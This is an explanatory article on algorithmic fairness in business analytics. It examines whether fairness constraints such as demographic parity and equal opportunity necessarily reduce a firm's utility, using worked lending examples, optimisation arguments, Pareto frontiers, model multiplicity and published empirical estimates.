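# When fairness constraints cost a business utility, and the four assumptions behind the claim

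## The claim that fairness costs a business money

A fairness constraint is a condition that an algorithm's decisions must meet, usually a limit on how far results may differ between groups, such as women and men. Many managers and researchers assume that such a constraint costs a firm money. They reason that the constraint rules out some decisions the firm could otherwise make, and the most profitable ones may be among them. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics*, De-Arteaga, Feuerriegel and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) argued that the claim of an inherent trade-off rests on four assumptions, and that the usual causes of biased algorithms often make one of them false.

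### How a firm decides with a predictive model

A predictive model uses what a firm knows about a person to estimate something it does not yet know. A lender, for instance, starts with records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and payment histories, and of whether each borrower repaid. A training procedure searches for the model whose estimates best fit those records. The lender then runs the model on new applicants, approves everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above a cut-off, and declines the rest.

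Employers screen job applications in much the same way, and other firms use models to set prices or choose whom to serve. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe two such policies that affected groups unequally. The American retailer Staples adjusted its online prices according to how close a customer was to competitors' stores. Low-income customers often lived farther from those stores and so paid more. Amazon offered free same-day delivery first in zip codes with many members of Prime, its subscription service. Some mostly Black neighbourhoods went without it even though every neighbourhood around them had it. Amazon said it had used no data on race.

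To see where money comes into this, take an invented lender with 200 applicants, 100 in group A and 100 in group B. A repaid loan earns the lender $100 and a default loses it $300. If an applicant repays with probability $p$, the expected profit in dollars is

$$100p - 300(1-p) = 400p - 300,$$

which is zero at $p = 0.75$. That is the lender's break-even point: above it a loan makes money on average, and below it a loan loses money. The applicants fall into three bands.

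| Chance of repaying | Expected profit per loan | Group A applicants (would repay) | Group B applicants (would repay) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $60 | 70 (63) | 40 (36) |
| 70% | −$20 | 30 (21) | 30 (21) |
| 50% | −$100 | 0 (0) | 30 (15) |

A lender that looks only at these sums approves the 110 people in the top band and expects to make $6,600.

Profit differs from accuracy, though people often use one as a stand-in for the other. If the lender wanted as many correct predictions as possible, it would approve everyone with a better than even chance of repaying, including the middle band. On average, it would then correctly predict the outcome for 156 of the 200 applicants instead of 132, but its expected profit would fall to $5,400 because a default costs three times what a repaid loan earns.

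Even the $6,600 may not measure exactly what the firm wants. Business utility is the firm's ultimate goal, such as long-run profit. The optimised objective is the measurable quantity, estimated from data, that the training procedure maximises or minimises. For the lender, that might be repayment on past loans, which leaves out whether a satisfied borrower comes back for a mortgage. An employer wants the most qualified candidates but may predict their performance reviews or future sales instead. The two quantities can differ, and much of the argument about fairness and profit comes from treating them as the same.

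### Two definitions of a fair decision

Fairness needs a measurable definition before anyone can put a price on it. Write $D=1$ when the lender approves an applicant, $Y=1$ when the applicant would repay, and $G$ for the applicant's group. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal approval rates:

$$P(D=1 \mid G=A) = P(D=1 \mid G=B).$$

The profit-seeking lender approves 70% of group A and 40% of group B, so it misses demographic parity by 30 percentage points. It would also fail the 80 percent rule, a looser standard in American discrimination law, because group B's approval rate is about 57% of group A's. Under that rule, a selection rate below 80% of another group's creates a presumption of adverse impact.

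Equal opportunity compares only the people who would succeed. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed it, and for a loan it reads:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=A) = P(D=1 \mid Y=1, G=B).$$

In group A, 84 people would repay, and the lender approves 63 of them (75%). In group B, 72 would repay, and the lender approves 36 of them (50%). A creditworthy person in group B is therefore less likely to get a loan than one in group A.

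Even a lender with perfect foresight can satisfy one criterion and violate the other. It would approve exactly the 84 people in group A and the 72 in group B who would repay. This satisfies equal opportunity, since every future repayer gets a loan, but violates demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues considered this a serious fault in demographic parity, which they wrote "often cripples the utility" a firm could hope for. They also objected that a lender can meet demographic parity by approving people likely to repay in one group and people unlikely to repay in the other, as long as the approval rates match.

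Equal opportunity has its own weakness, because applying it requires knowing which applicants would have repaid. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point to the history of American lenders marking qualified Black applicants as likely defaulters. Where those labels remain in the data, any rates are computed from a wrong count of the people who deserved a loan.

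### The trade-off as its proponents state it

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, gave the argument a clean form, in the setting of bail. They score a rule for detaining defendants by its "immediate utility", the violent crime it prevents minus the cost of detention:

$$u(d,c) = E[\,Y d(X) - c\,d(X)\,].$$

In this formula $d(X)$ is the probability of detaining a person with attributes $X$, $Y$ is 1 if that person would commit a violent crime when released, and $c$ is the cost of detaining one person, in units of crime prevented. The best unconstrained rule detains everyone whose risk is at least $c$, whatever their group, so $c$ is a cut-off like the lender's 75%. Under demographic parity the best rule generally needs a different cut-off for each group. Because the two rules differ, Corbett-Davies and colleagues conclude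 that "fairness has a cost". Using records from Broward County, Florida, they found that the loss in public safety could be substantial.

The lender's table shows why this is persuasive. To bring group B's approval rate up to 70%, the lender would have to make loans on which it expects to lose $20 each, or else turn away people in group A who are worth $60 each. A general proof shows that adding a constraint can never raise the best achievable value of an objective. Corbett-Davies and colleagues chose the word "immediate" deliberately, because their measure leaves out the long-term, systemic effects of a decision rule.

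Operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, has a name for the size of the loss. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, defined it for a planner who divides resources among several parties:

$$\text{price of fairness} = \frac{\text{total utility of the best plan} - \text{total utility of the fair plan}}{\text{total utility of the best plan}}.$$

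The best plan by this measure is the one with the largest total utility, however unequal the shares. Bertsimas and colleagues worked out upper limits on the price of fairness, the share of that total lost by choosing a fair plan instead, for two notions of fairness. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Proportional fairness picks the allocation from which no switch would bring the parties percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) later improved on those limits, including for parties whose largest possible gains differ.

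The standard example comes from air traffic. When bad weather cuts capacity, the US Federal Aviation Administration reassigns take-off and landing slots among the airlines. Its established method follows the order of the original schedule. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, replayed two days of severe weather with four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights. For 13 May 2005, the plan with the least total delay saved 4,230 minutes compared with the established method. One airline got 2,250 of those minutes, two got 990 each and the fourth got none. The max-min plan saved each airline 967.5 minutes, or 3,870 in total, so the price of fairness was about 8.5% of the largest possible saving.

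Bertsimas and colleagues then counted delay by passenger instead of by flight. For the same day and airlines, the price of fairness rose to about 31%. Two of the airlines carried roughly 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the other two, so shifting delay savings away from them lost more of the total savings. Both figures are valid, but the price of fairness more than tripled when the unit of utility changed. This is a reason to check what a firm has counted before accepting its estimate of the loss from fairness.

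The airline case is also unusually simple. The planner divides minutes of delay among four known parties, and those minutes are close to what the airlines care about. Fairness there means an even split of the savings, not equal approval rates between groups of applicants. A lender has to infer its profits from old loans, and its decisions can alter who applies next year. The airlines' combined loss is therefore good evidence that fairness can reduce total utility, but weaker evidence about what a lender would lose.

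### What hangs on the claim

A firm that expects fairness to reduce its profit has little reason to adopt it voluntarily or to check whether that expectation is correct. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that even where a fairer model would cost nothing, a firm is unlikely to end up with it unless the objective explicitly includes fairness. The belief in a trade-off can therefore persist even where it is false, because firms that hold it don't look for a fairer model that is equally profitable.

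The claim also matters in court. American disparate-impact law covers practices that burden a protected group more than others, and a firm can defend such a practice as a "business necessity". Fazelpour (2024) explains in *Disciplining Deliberation* that the central question is whether the practice serves a legitimate aim that no alternative would adequately serve. He quotes Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who in 2016 called the weighing of this defence "the crux of disparate impact analysis". If fairness necessarily costs money, a firm can make this defence more easily, and a firm with a duty to look for less discriminatory models will find fewer that adequately serve its aim.

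Some scholars welcome algorithms here because a model's trade-off, unlike a manager's judgement, can be plotted on a chart. Fazelpour is more cautious. The chart usually shows predictive accuracy, as a proxy for what the business wants, against a fairness measure. Its shape depends on earlier choices about which outcome to predict and which data to collect. A court that treated the curve as a fact about the business would be accepting those choices without examining them.

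Cooper and Abrams go further and object to drawing the curve at all. In their example of an ordinary trade-off, a company has a fixed stock of steel, so building more planes means building fewer cars. They argue that treating accuracy and fairness the same way is a moral choice, because it rules out from the start the possibility that the accurate decision is also the fair one. It also puts the burden of justification on those who favor fairness. Researchers write about the "cost of fairness" and seldom about the "cost of accuracy", although the same curve shows both. And if the recorded outcomes reflect past discrimination, measuring accuracy against them partly rewards decisions that repeat it.

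How far this objection applies to a business is debatable. It is mainly about accuracy, and a lender that really loses $20 on a loan loses it however the problem is framed. The objection is stronger against the $20 figure itself, because the lender estimates its average loss on applicants in the middle band from records, and those records may be wrong in a way that differs between the groups.

### The four assumptions

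De-Arteaga and colleagues keep the vocabulary of trade-offs and ask what has to be true for one to be unavoidable. They list four conditions:

1. The objective is strictly convex, which means that the loss has the shape of a bowl with a single lowest point (or, for a profit to be maximised, a hill with a single peak), so that only one solution is best.
2. There is no sampling bias, so the people in the training data are representative of the people the model will decide about.
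3. The optimised objective matches the business utility, and the firm measures it without error.
4. There are no feedback loops, so today's decisions do not change the people, data or profits that the model will meet later.

A simple counterexample is a bank that systematically underestimates how likely women are to repay. The error harms both the women it turns away and the bank, which misses the profit on their loans. If the bank corrects the estimate, it becomes fairer and earns more. Under its original estimates, though, making those loans in the name of fairness would have appeared to cost the bank money.

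If one of these assumptions fails, fairness doesn't necessarily cost the business money, but it isn't guaranteed to be profitable either. Feedback, for example, can hurt the firm as well as help it. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe cases in which fairness still has a cost, such as when a model is too simple to fit two different groups well at once, so improving predictions for the smaller group worsens them for the larger.

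## Why a constraint appears to cost utility

The argument that fairness costs money starts from a proof that needs no data at all. Write $S$ for the set of decision rules a firm could adopt and $F$ for the rules in $S$ that meet the fairness constraint. Let $V$ be the quantity the firm's algorithm maximises, such as expected profit estimated from old loans. The unconstrained choice, $a$, is the rule with the highest $V$ in $S$, and the fair choice, $f$, is the rule with the highest $V$ in $F$. Every rule in $F$ also belongs to $S$, so the firm could already have picked $f$ when it picked $a$. If $f$ had scored higher, $a$ would not have been the best rule in $S$. Therefore

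$$V(f) \le V(a).$$

This follows almost directly from the definition of an optimum. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define the solution of a problem as the point with the smallest loss among all those that satisfy the constraints, and a new constraint can only remove points from that set. The proof works for any definition of fairness and any $V$, however badly $V$ measures what the firm wants.

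The inequality allows a tie. If some fair rule scores as high as $a$, the firm can adopt it and lose nothing. The firm loses utility, meaning $V(f) < V(a)$, exactly when every top-scoring rule is unfair. This usually happens because only one rule has the top score and that rule lies outside $F$.

### Convex losses and concave profits

Strict convexity matters because it ensures that there is at most one best model. A loss function is strictly convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph lies above the graph. If two different models tied for the lowest loss, a model with the average of their parameters would have a lower loss than either. As long as the firm is free to use that model too, the original two could not have been the best.

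For a quantity that the firm maximises, the matching condition is strict concavity, because minimising a loss $L$ is the same as maximising $-L$. De-Arteaga and colleagues first assume a strictly convex utility function, which is the wrong condition if utility is to be maximised. For example, when $x$ is between −1 and 1, $x^2$ has a single best point at 0 if it is a loss, but two equally good ones at −1 and 1 if it is a profit. They clearly mean a loss, since they go on to attribute ties to objectives that are non-convex, or convex but not strictly so.

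A strictly convex loss rules out ties for the best rule, but other conditions can too. The utility that Corbett-Davies and colleagues used for bail decisions is linear in the decision rule, so it is neither strictly convex nor strictly concave, yet they proved that the best rule is unique. Their proof assumes that defendants' risks are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1, with no concentration of people at any single value. Almost nobody then sits exactly on the cut-off, where detaining and releasing would be equally good. A firm therefore can't show that a fairness constraint leaves its utility unchanged just by pointing out that its objective isn't strictly convex. It has to show that a fair rule achieves the highest possible utility.

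### What parity costs one lender

Now take a larger lender, with 1,000 applicants in each group. A repaid loan still earns $100, but a default loses $400, so the expected profit in dollars on a loan becomes

$$500p - 400,$$

which puts the break-even point at 80%.

| Group | Chance of repaying | Applicants | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 600 | $50 |
| A | 60% | 400 | −$100 |
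| B | 90% | 300 | $50 |
| B | 75% | 700 | −$25 |

With no constraint, the lender approves the 900 applicants in the two 90% bands and expects a profit of $45,000. No other rule does as well, because each of these loans adds to profit and every other loan reduces it. The lender approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so its only optimum violates demographic parity. Both conditions for a strict loss hold, even though profit is a sum over applicants and has no curvature.

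To find the best rule with equal approval rates, let the lender approve the same number of people from each group, starting with the likeliest to repay, and raise that number step by step. For the first 300, each extra pair (one person from A and one from B) brings in $100. Between 300 and 600, the person from A still earns $50 while the person from B loses $25, so each pair adds $25. Beyond 600 each pair loses $125. The lender should therefore stop at 600 from each group, an approval rate of 60%, and its expected profit is

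$$900 \times 50 - 300 \times 25 = 37{,}500.$$

Parity costs it $7,500, or one sixth of its profit. It could have reached parity by turning away half of the good applicants in group A instead, but that would have cut its profit to $30,000.

Equal opportunity costs even more, despite its reputation as the cheaper standard. On average, 780 people in group A and 795 in group B would repay. The unconstrained lender approves 540 of those in A (69%) and 270 of those in B (34%). Bringing B up to 69% requires about 374 more loans from the 75% band, which costs roughly $9,350. The cost is higher because group B contains slightly more future repayers than group A, but the lender has a harder time recognising them.

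In one sense, the lender's original rule is already fair, because it holds everyone to the same 80% standard. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call this one important understanding of equality. A constraint that required only a common cut-off would cost the lender nothing. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, objects that definitions of this kind build the firm's interests into the meaning of fairness, since they count a decision as biased only when it departs from profit maximisation. In his hypothetical case, an algorithm passes over a Black employee for promotion because it predicts that she is likely to have children, and an economist clears the algorithm because it maximises profits as intended. Whether or not the objection holds, the $7,500 is what this lender loses by meeting demographic parity, which is only one definition of fairness.

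### Group cut-offs and the price of a constraint

As in the bail case, the best rule under demographic parity gives each group its own cut-off, because the lender does best by approving the applicants in each group who are most likely to repay. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the best rule under equal false positive rates also gives each group its own cut-off. In their setting, equal false positive rates mean that defendants who would not go on to commit a violent crime are detained at the same rate in every group.

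A Lagrange multiplier tells the lender how far apart to set the cut-offs. It puts a price on the gap between the groups instead of forbidding it. Let $r_A$ and $r_B$ be the approval rates under a rule $d$, and let the lender maximise

$$V(d) - \lambda\,(r_A - r_B).$$

One more approval in group A widens the gap by 1/1,000, so it costs the lender an extra $\lambda/1000$. One more approval in group B earns it the same amount. The lender now approves an applicant when

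$$\text{group A: } 500p - 400 - \frac{\lambda}{1000} \ge 0, \qquad \text{group B: } 500p - 400 + \frac{\lambda}{1000} \ge 0.$$

Under parity the lender approves 300 of the 700 people in B's 75% band and declines the other 400. It can't tell them apart, so it has to draw lots or use some other tiebreaker. Approving only some of them makes sense only if these loans exactly break even once the price is included. The price must offset a loss of $25 per loan, so $\lambda$ is 25,000, or $250 for each percentage point of the gap. The cut-offs become 85% for group A and 75% for group B. Raising A's cut-off changes nothing in this example, because nobody in group A has a repayment probability between 80% and 85%.

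*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formulas for the cut-offs of a firm that maximises accuracy. Under demographic parity, the multiplier shifts a group's cut-off in inverse proportion to the group's share of the population, so the smaller group's cut-off moves further. Under equal opportunity, the shift also depends on a person's probability of repaying, because approving someone likely to repay does more to raise the approval rate among repayers.

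Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because it measures how much profit the firm would gain if the constraint were slightly looser. The lender can check the figure directly. Closing the gap by one point takes 10 more loans to group B at a loss of $25 each, which is $250. A rule that allowed a 40-point gap would have a shadow price of zero, because the lender's gap is only 30 points without the rule. At a limit of exactly 30 points, the shadow price is ambiguous, since tightening the limit by a point costs $250 but loosening it gains nothing. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that in problems with kinks like this one, a multiplier gives only an upper bound on the shadow price.

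The multiplier also helps a firm set a penalty for unfairness. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a firm can either impose a strict limit while training its model or add a penalty for unfairness to the model's loss. The penalty is often easier to compute with, but it doesn't guarantee any particular level of fairness. For this lender, a penalty below $250 a point would change nothing, and any penalty above $250 would close the gap completely.

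### Early estimates of the cost

Hardt and colleagues made one of the first estimates for lending. They used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 and, for each of four racial groups, the share of people at each score who later defaulted. Their imagined lender breaks even when 82% of borrowers don't default, a rate that corresponded to a common cut-off score of 620 for prime loans. They computed the most profitable cut-offs under several rules.

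| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Same score cut-off for every group | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds is stricter than equal opportunity because it requires equal approval rates across groups among people who would default as well as among people who would repay. It cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity because the lender had to classify every group as poorly as the group whose scores were least informative. Ignoring race is also a constraint, and it cost the lender 0.7% of its profit (first row of the table).

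These percentages are poor evidence of what a real bank would lose, because Hardt and colleagues counted people as defaulters if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account within about two years. Someone with a score of 620 had an 18% chance of doing that, but only about a 2% chance of defaulting on an individual new loan. They chose the broader measure because it showed the difference between the rules more clearly. The figures are still good evidence that the choice of fairness definition matters a great deal, since demographic parity cost over four times as much as equal opportunity.

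Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the loss of safety in the bail case using records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County. They trained a model to predict arrest for a violent crime within two years, fixed the share detained at 30%, and compared the safest possible rule with the safest rule under each constraint. They averaged the results over 100 random splits of the data.

| Constraint | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees who were low risk |
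|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates at the same number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

With the number of detainees fixed, each low-risk person jailed because of a constraint replaces a higher-risk person, who goes free. The last row depends heavily on a judgement about which factors are legitimate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues allowed only prior convictions. If they had allowed every variable in the data, the constraint would have had no effect, so it would not have reduced utility.

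*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) also uses American credit scores for white and Black borrowers. It imposes a standard called sufficiency, which requires that the share of approved people who repay be the same in each group, and likewise the share of declined people who would have repaid. Imposing this standard lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 86.8%. This small drop can't be compared with the profit shares that Hardt and colleagues calculated, because accuracy gives equal weight to a default and a missed good loan.

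All of these estimates measure $V$. They show how much a constraint reduces the measured objective, assuming that the recorded outcomes are correct and the population is fixed. Under those assumptions, the losses are real, and some are large.

### The Pareto frontier

A firm can choose a rule between full parity and no constraint. The Pareto frontier is the set of rules for which neither utility nor fairness can improve without the other getting worse. For the lender, it is a straight line from a profit of $45,000 with a 30-point gap to $37,500 with no gap. The 80 percent rule falls between these two points. It requires an approval rate of at least 48% for group B, which takes 180 extra loans and leaves a profit of $40,500. The rule that approves only 300 people from each group isn't on the frontier, since the lender can achieve the same parity with $7,500 more profit.

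The way a firm writes its constraint determines which point it reaches. De-Arteaga and colleagues formalise the 80 percent rule as a limit of 0.8 on the difference between two selection rates, but the legal rule concerns their ratio. Their version would let an employer select 90% of men and 10% of women.

The lender's frontier is straight only because everyone in B's lower band has the same chance of repaying. Suppose instead that group B had $n$ applicants at every percentage point around the 80% mark. Lowering the cut-off by $t$ points would bring in $nt$ people. Each percentage point below break-even costs $5 a loan, so the average loss on these people would be $2.5t$ dollars and the total loss would be

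$$nt \times 2.5t = 2.5\,n t^2.$$

Half the adjustment would then reduce utility by only a quarter as much as the full adjustment. The first additional people a firm accepts are those it almost accepted anyway, so a modest improvement in fairness can reduce utility very little even where full parity would reduce it a lot.

Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proved that if a firm may choose at random between models, each equal step towards equalized odds, which he also calls separation, reduces utility by at least as much as the one before. On a standard test dataset called Bank, his models kept nearly all of their utility until they were close to full fairness, and then utility dropped steeply. He measured utility by how much information a prediction carries about the true outcome, so the drop could be more or less steep when measured in money.

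Even a better algorithm can't get past the frontier without more information about applicants. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) showed that the frontier's position depends on how the chances of success are distributed in each group, on what the firm and the applicants gain or lose, and on the fairness measure. It proved that the rules on the frontier always use group-specific cut-offs, for a much wider range of fairness measures than the 2016 and 2017 papers covered and for partial as well as full fairness. It also examined an existing algorithm that predicted high incomes from US census data without access to the protected attribute. When the algorithm optimised for both accuracy and parity, its decisions still came close to group-specific cut-offs, because other variables revealed enough about group membership. Removing the attribute from the data therefore doesn't ensure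 that a firm treats groups the same.

Some of the rules on the frontier look perverse. Wilms and Heitz considered a fairness measure that compares how much each group benefits from decisions, such as decisions to give a medical treatment that helps people who have a disease and harms people who don't. For most of the frontier, the best rule in one group accepted the people with the *lowest* chance of success. This equalises average benefits with the least loss of utility to the decision-maker, but few people would call it fair to those passed over. Under demographic parity, by contrast, the best rule always prefers the people more likely to repay. Their theorem covers only one fairness measure at a time, whereas sufficiency imposes two conditions at once. In the credit-score calculation, no simple cut-off could produce the best rule for white borrowers under sufficiency.

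What a firm gives up by moving along the frontier also depends on the fairness measure. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, studied fairness as equal error rates. When an algorithm can use group membership, it can give each group the lowest error that the data allow, so the only way to narrow the remaining gap is to make more mistakes about the better-served group. When it can't use group membership, some points on the frontier may have higher errors for both groups than the firm could have achieved. Liang and colleagues show that this happens only with inputs they call group-skewed, where one group has the higher error even under the algorithm that suits it best. One cause could be medical records that are less accurate for poorer patients. The lender's move to parity, by contrast, takes no loans away from group A and gives 300 more to group B.

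A frontier drawn from real data is also only an estimate. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) works out how far a model trained on limited data can fall short of the true frontier, and finds that the shortfall can affect groups unequally. If a firm has few records on one group, part of the trade-off it sees may therefore come from that shortage of data.

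### When a trade-off is unavoidable

With a single profit-maximising cut-off, demographic parity costs nothing if the same share of each group lies above that cut-off. Equal average risk doesn't guarantee this. Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at the high end, and a common cut-off detained more of that group. They accept that the shares could match by coincidence but consider it unlikely in practice.

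Xu gives a more general condition for equalized odds. His theorem assumes that, among people with the same true outcome, the other available data contain no information about which group a person belongs to, and that no outcome is exclusive to one group. Under these conditions, the best model that satisfies equalized odds is exactly as good as the best model that ignores group membership. So there is a strict trade-off exactly when knowing a person's group improves the prediction.

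The first of these assumptions is demanding, because incomes and postcodes usually differ between groups even among people who repay their loans. Xu acknowledges that the condition may fail for raw data. Without such assumptions, he finds no general rule that more utility must mean less fairness. For example, if the available data determine the outcome perfectly, a perfect prediction satisfies equalized odds and loses no utility. A strict trade-off is common in realistic data, but whether it occurs depends on the population and the fairness measure. The proof at the start shows only that a constraint can't increase $V$.

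### From the optimised objective to business utility

So far the lender's objective and its business utility have been the same thing. Let $U$ be the true business utility of a rule, in the same units as $V$. Adding and subtracting $V$ gives an identity:

$$U(f) - U(a) = \big[V(f) - V(a)\big] + \big[(U-V)(f) - (U-V)(a)\big].$$

The left-hand side is the actual change in the business's utility under the fairness constraint. The first bracket is the change in the optimised objective, which by the proof is never positive. The second bracket is the change in $U - V$, the amount by which the objective understates a rule's true value, from the unconstrained choice to the fair one.

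An error affects the comparison only if its size differs between the two rules. If the lender forgot to subtract $10,000 in rent, its estimate would be wrong by the same amount under both rules, and the second bracket would still be zero. An error that falls mainly on the people the constraint affects would change the second bracket. The lender's two rules differ only in 300 loans to group B, so the second bracket includes any mistake about those loans.

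Strict convexity, one of the four assumptions, concerns the first bracket of the identity. If it holds, there is only one best rule, and the bracket can be zero only if that rule is already fair. If it fails, several rules may tie for the best $V$. If one of them is fair, requiring fairness doesn't reduce utility, as long as the objective measures utility correctly.

The other three assumptions (no sampling bias, a correctly measured objective and no feedback loops) keep the second bracket at zero, because each rules out one way $V$ can differ from a rule's true worth. When one of them fails, the second bracket can be positive or negative. For the lender the first bracket is −$7,500, so parity is profitable if the 300 extra loans are each worth over $25 more than the lender estimated. If they are worth less than it estimated, parity costs more than $7,500.

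None of this refutes the original proof. If the lender knew $U$, it could maximise $U$ directly, and the same proof shows that no fairness constraint could improve on the result. When a fairness constraint raises profit, it does so compared with the rule the firm actually uses, and a firm that found and fixed its error might earn more still. But firms choose their rules by maximising $V$, because they can't observe $U$ when they decide. A manager who wants to know what a fairness constraint will cost therefore needs to estimate both brackets, and a chart of model performance against fairness shows only the first.

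## When many models are equally good: the convexity assumption

Suppose the 700 applicants in group B's lower band repay 80% of the time instead of 75%. That is the lender's break-even point, so it can approve all of them, none of them or any number in between and still expect a profit of $45,000. If it approves 300, it accepts 60% of each group and achieves demographic parity at no cost. It can also achieve equal opportunity at no cost by approving about 381.

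| Loans to B's lower band | Gap in approval rates | Profit if the band repays at 80% | Profit at 79% | Profit at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A ahead by 30 points | $45,000 | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 90 | A ahead by 21 points | $45,000 | $44,550 | $42,750 |
| 300 | None | $45,000 | $43,500 | $37,500 |
| 700 | B ahead by 40 points | $45,000 | $41,500 | $27,500 |

A near-tie doesn't require the coincidence that an exact tie like this does. At 79%, parity costs the lender $1,500, a fifth of what it cost at 75%. Even the exact tie is only in expected profit. If defaults are independent, the 300 extra loans raise the standard deviation of the lender's total profit from $4,500 to about $5,700, which would make a risk-averse lender worse off.

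### Flat bottoms and separate minima

The lender's profit is flat at its maximum, so more than one model achieves it. A loss can likewise be flat at its minimum when it is convex but not strictly convex. The best solutions then form one connected region, because the average of any two is also a best solution.

Even when many models share the lowest loss, a firm may not have a choice of decisions. Suppose the lender records each applicant's annual income in one column and monthly income in another. A scoring model can put all its weight on either column or split it between them without changing any applicant's score. These models have the same loss, but switching between them changes no loan decisions.

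Logistic regression, a standard method for credit scoring, has this property more generally. Its loss is strictly convex in each person's score even when it isn't strictly convex in the model's weights. Tied models therefore all give the same score to any given past borrower, though they can give different scores to a new applicant. For example, if exactly the same past borrowers had mortgages and home insurance, nobody can tell from the records which of the two matters, and tied models may give very different scores to a new applicant who has only one of them.

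The other way a loss can lack a unique minimum is by having several separate low points. The loss $(x^2-1)^2$ is lowest at $x=-1$ and $x=1$, and higher at their average, 0. Neural networks have losses with many separate low points, and training can end in any of them. The resulting models may disagree even about people in the training data. Islam, Pan and Foulds (2021), in *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?*, illustrate this with two lines that each divide a set of people into predicted successes and failures. Each line misclassifies two people, but one misclassifies two from the same group and the other misclassifies one from each group. A firm that only counted mistakes would have no reason to prefer either line.

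In practice, firms choose among models that are nearly tied. If $L(h)$ is the loss of a model $h$, and $h^*$ is the best model in the set $H$ that the firm is willing to consider, the models within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best are

$$R(\varepsilon) = \{h \in H : L(h) \le L(h^*) + \varepsilon\}.$$

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) uses this definition. Researchers call $R(\varepsilon)$ the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of the same crime. Model multiplicity means that many models in this set decide differently about individuals or groups.

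Strict convexity rules out exact ties for the best model but allows many near-ties. Near its minimum, a smooth bowl-shaped loss is roughly $L(h^*) + \tfrac{c}{2}x^2$, where $x$ is the distance from the best model and $c$ is the curvature. If the firm tolerates an extra loss of $\varepsilon$, it can move a distance of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/c}$. If it tolerates only a hundredth as much extra loss, it can still move a tenth as far. So even when the convexity assumption holds, a firm may be able to improve fairness considerably with very little extra loss.

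### Why near-ties are common and firms miss them

Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no model can predict, such as illness or job loss. When an applicant is close to the break-even point, approving and declining are almost equally good, so two models can disagree about many of these applicants and still perform about equally well overall. Chance also makes it hard to identify the better model. If two equally accurate models disagree about 100 of 1,000 test applicants, their measured accuracies will typically differ by about one percentage point through chance alone.

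Overlapping information creates more near-ties. Income, rent and postcode are often correlated, so a model that relies on postcode may predict repayment about as well as one that relies on income, yet approve a different mix of people. Many training procedures also use random numbers. A random forest, for example, combines many decision trees, each grown on a random sample of the records, so training it again with a different random seed (the number that starts the random sequence) produces a different forest.

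A firm may not choose the fair model even when it is as profitable as the others. For the lender whose lower band exactly breaks even, a rule of "approve when expected profit is above zero" leaves group B 30 points behind, while "zero or above" puts it 40 points ahead. Parity is just as profitable, but the lender reaches it only if someone decides to approve 300 of the applicants in the lower band.

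### Training many models and choosing among them

Islam and colleagues tested whether a wide search could find fairer models that were just as accurate. On each of four public datasets, they trained 96 ordinary neural networks with different settings, such as size and learning rate, and kept the most accurate. They then trained 960 networks with each of two fairness methods. One method adds a penalty for unequal predictions across groups, including combinations such as Black women. The other trains a second network to predict people's group from the main network's predictions, and penalises the main network when the second is correct. From these, they kept the fairest network that was at least as accurate as the ordinary one they had kept, measured on a development set of records held back for choosing between models. They then compared the chosen networks on new test records.

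On COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants and reoffending, the second method reduced the racial gap in predictions from 14.5 percentage points to 2.6, and accuracy rose slightly, from 68.8% to 69.4%. On census data, accuracy rose by 0.2 points while the gender gap narrowed only from 18.4 points to 14.9. On a set of patient records, the age gap barely moved, from 39.7 points to 38.9. The method narrowed the gap without lowering accuracy in all three cases, but the reduction ranged from most of the gap to almost none of it.

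This is partly because the penalty reduced overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data that don't recur in new data. When Islam and colleagues switched off the usual safeguards against overfitting on COMPAS, the larger ordinary networks did better than the fair ones on the training records and worse on the test records. A firm that already controls overfitting well has less to gain from the penalty. The comparison also favoured the fair methods somewhat, because each had ten times as many networks to choose from. In a smaller search that tried ten penalty sizes and varied nothing else, no fair network matched the ordinary one's accuracy on the development sets of the census data or a bank's marketing data.

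A firm can also retrain its existing model many times and pick the fairest result, without adding a fairness penalty to the training. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) tried this on census incomes and German credit records. They trained 10,000 versions of each type of model by resampling the training data and, for random forests, also changing the seed. They repeatedly drew up to 100 versions, picked the one with the smallest gap in selection rates on one set of records, and checked it on another.

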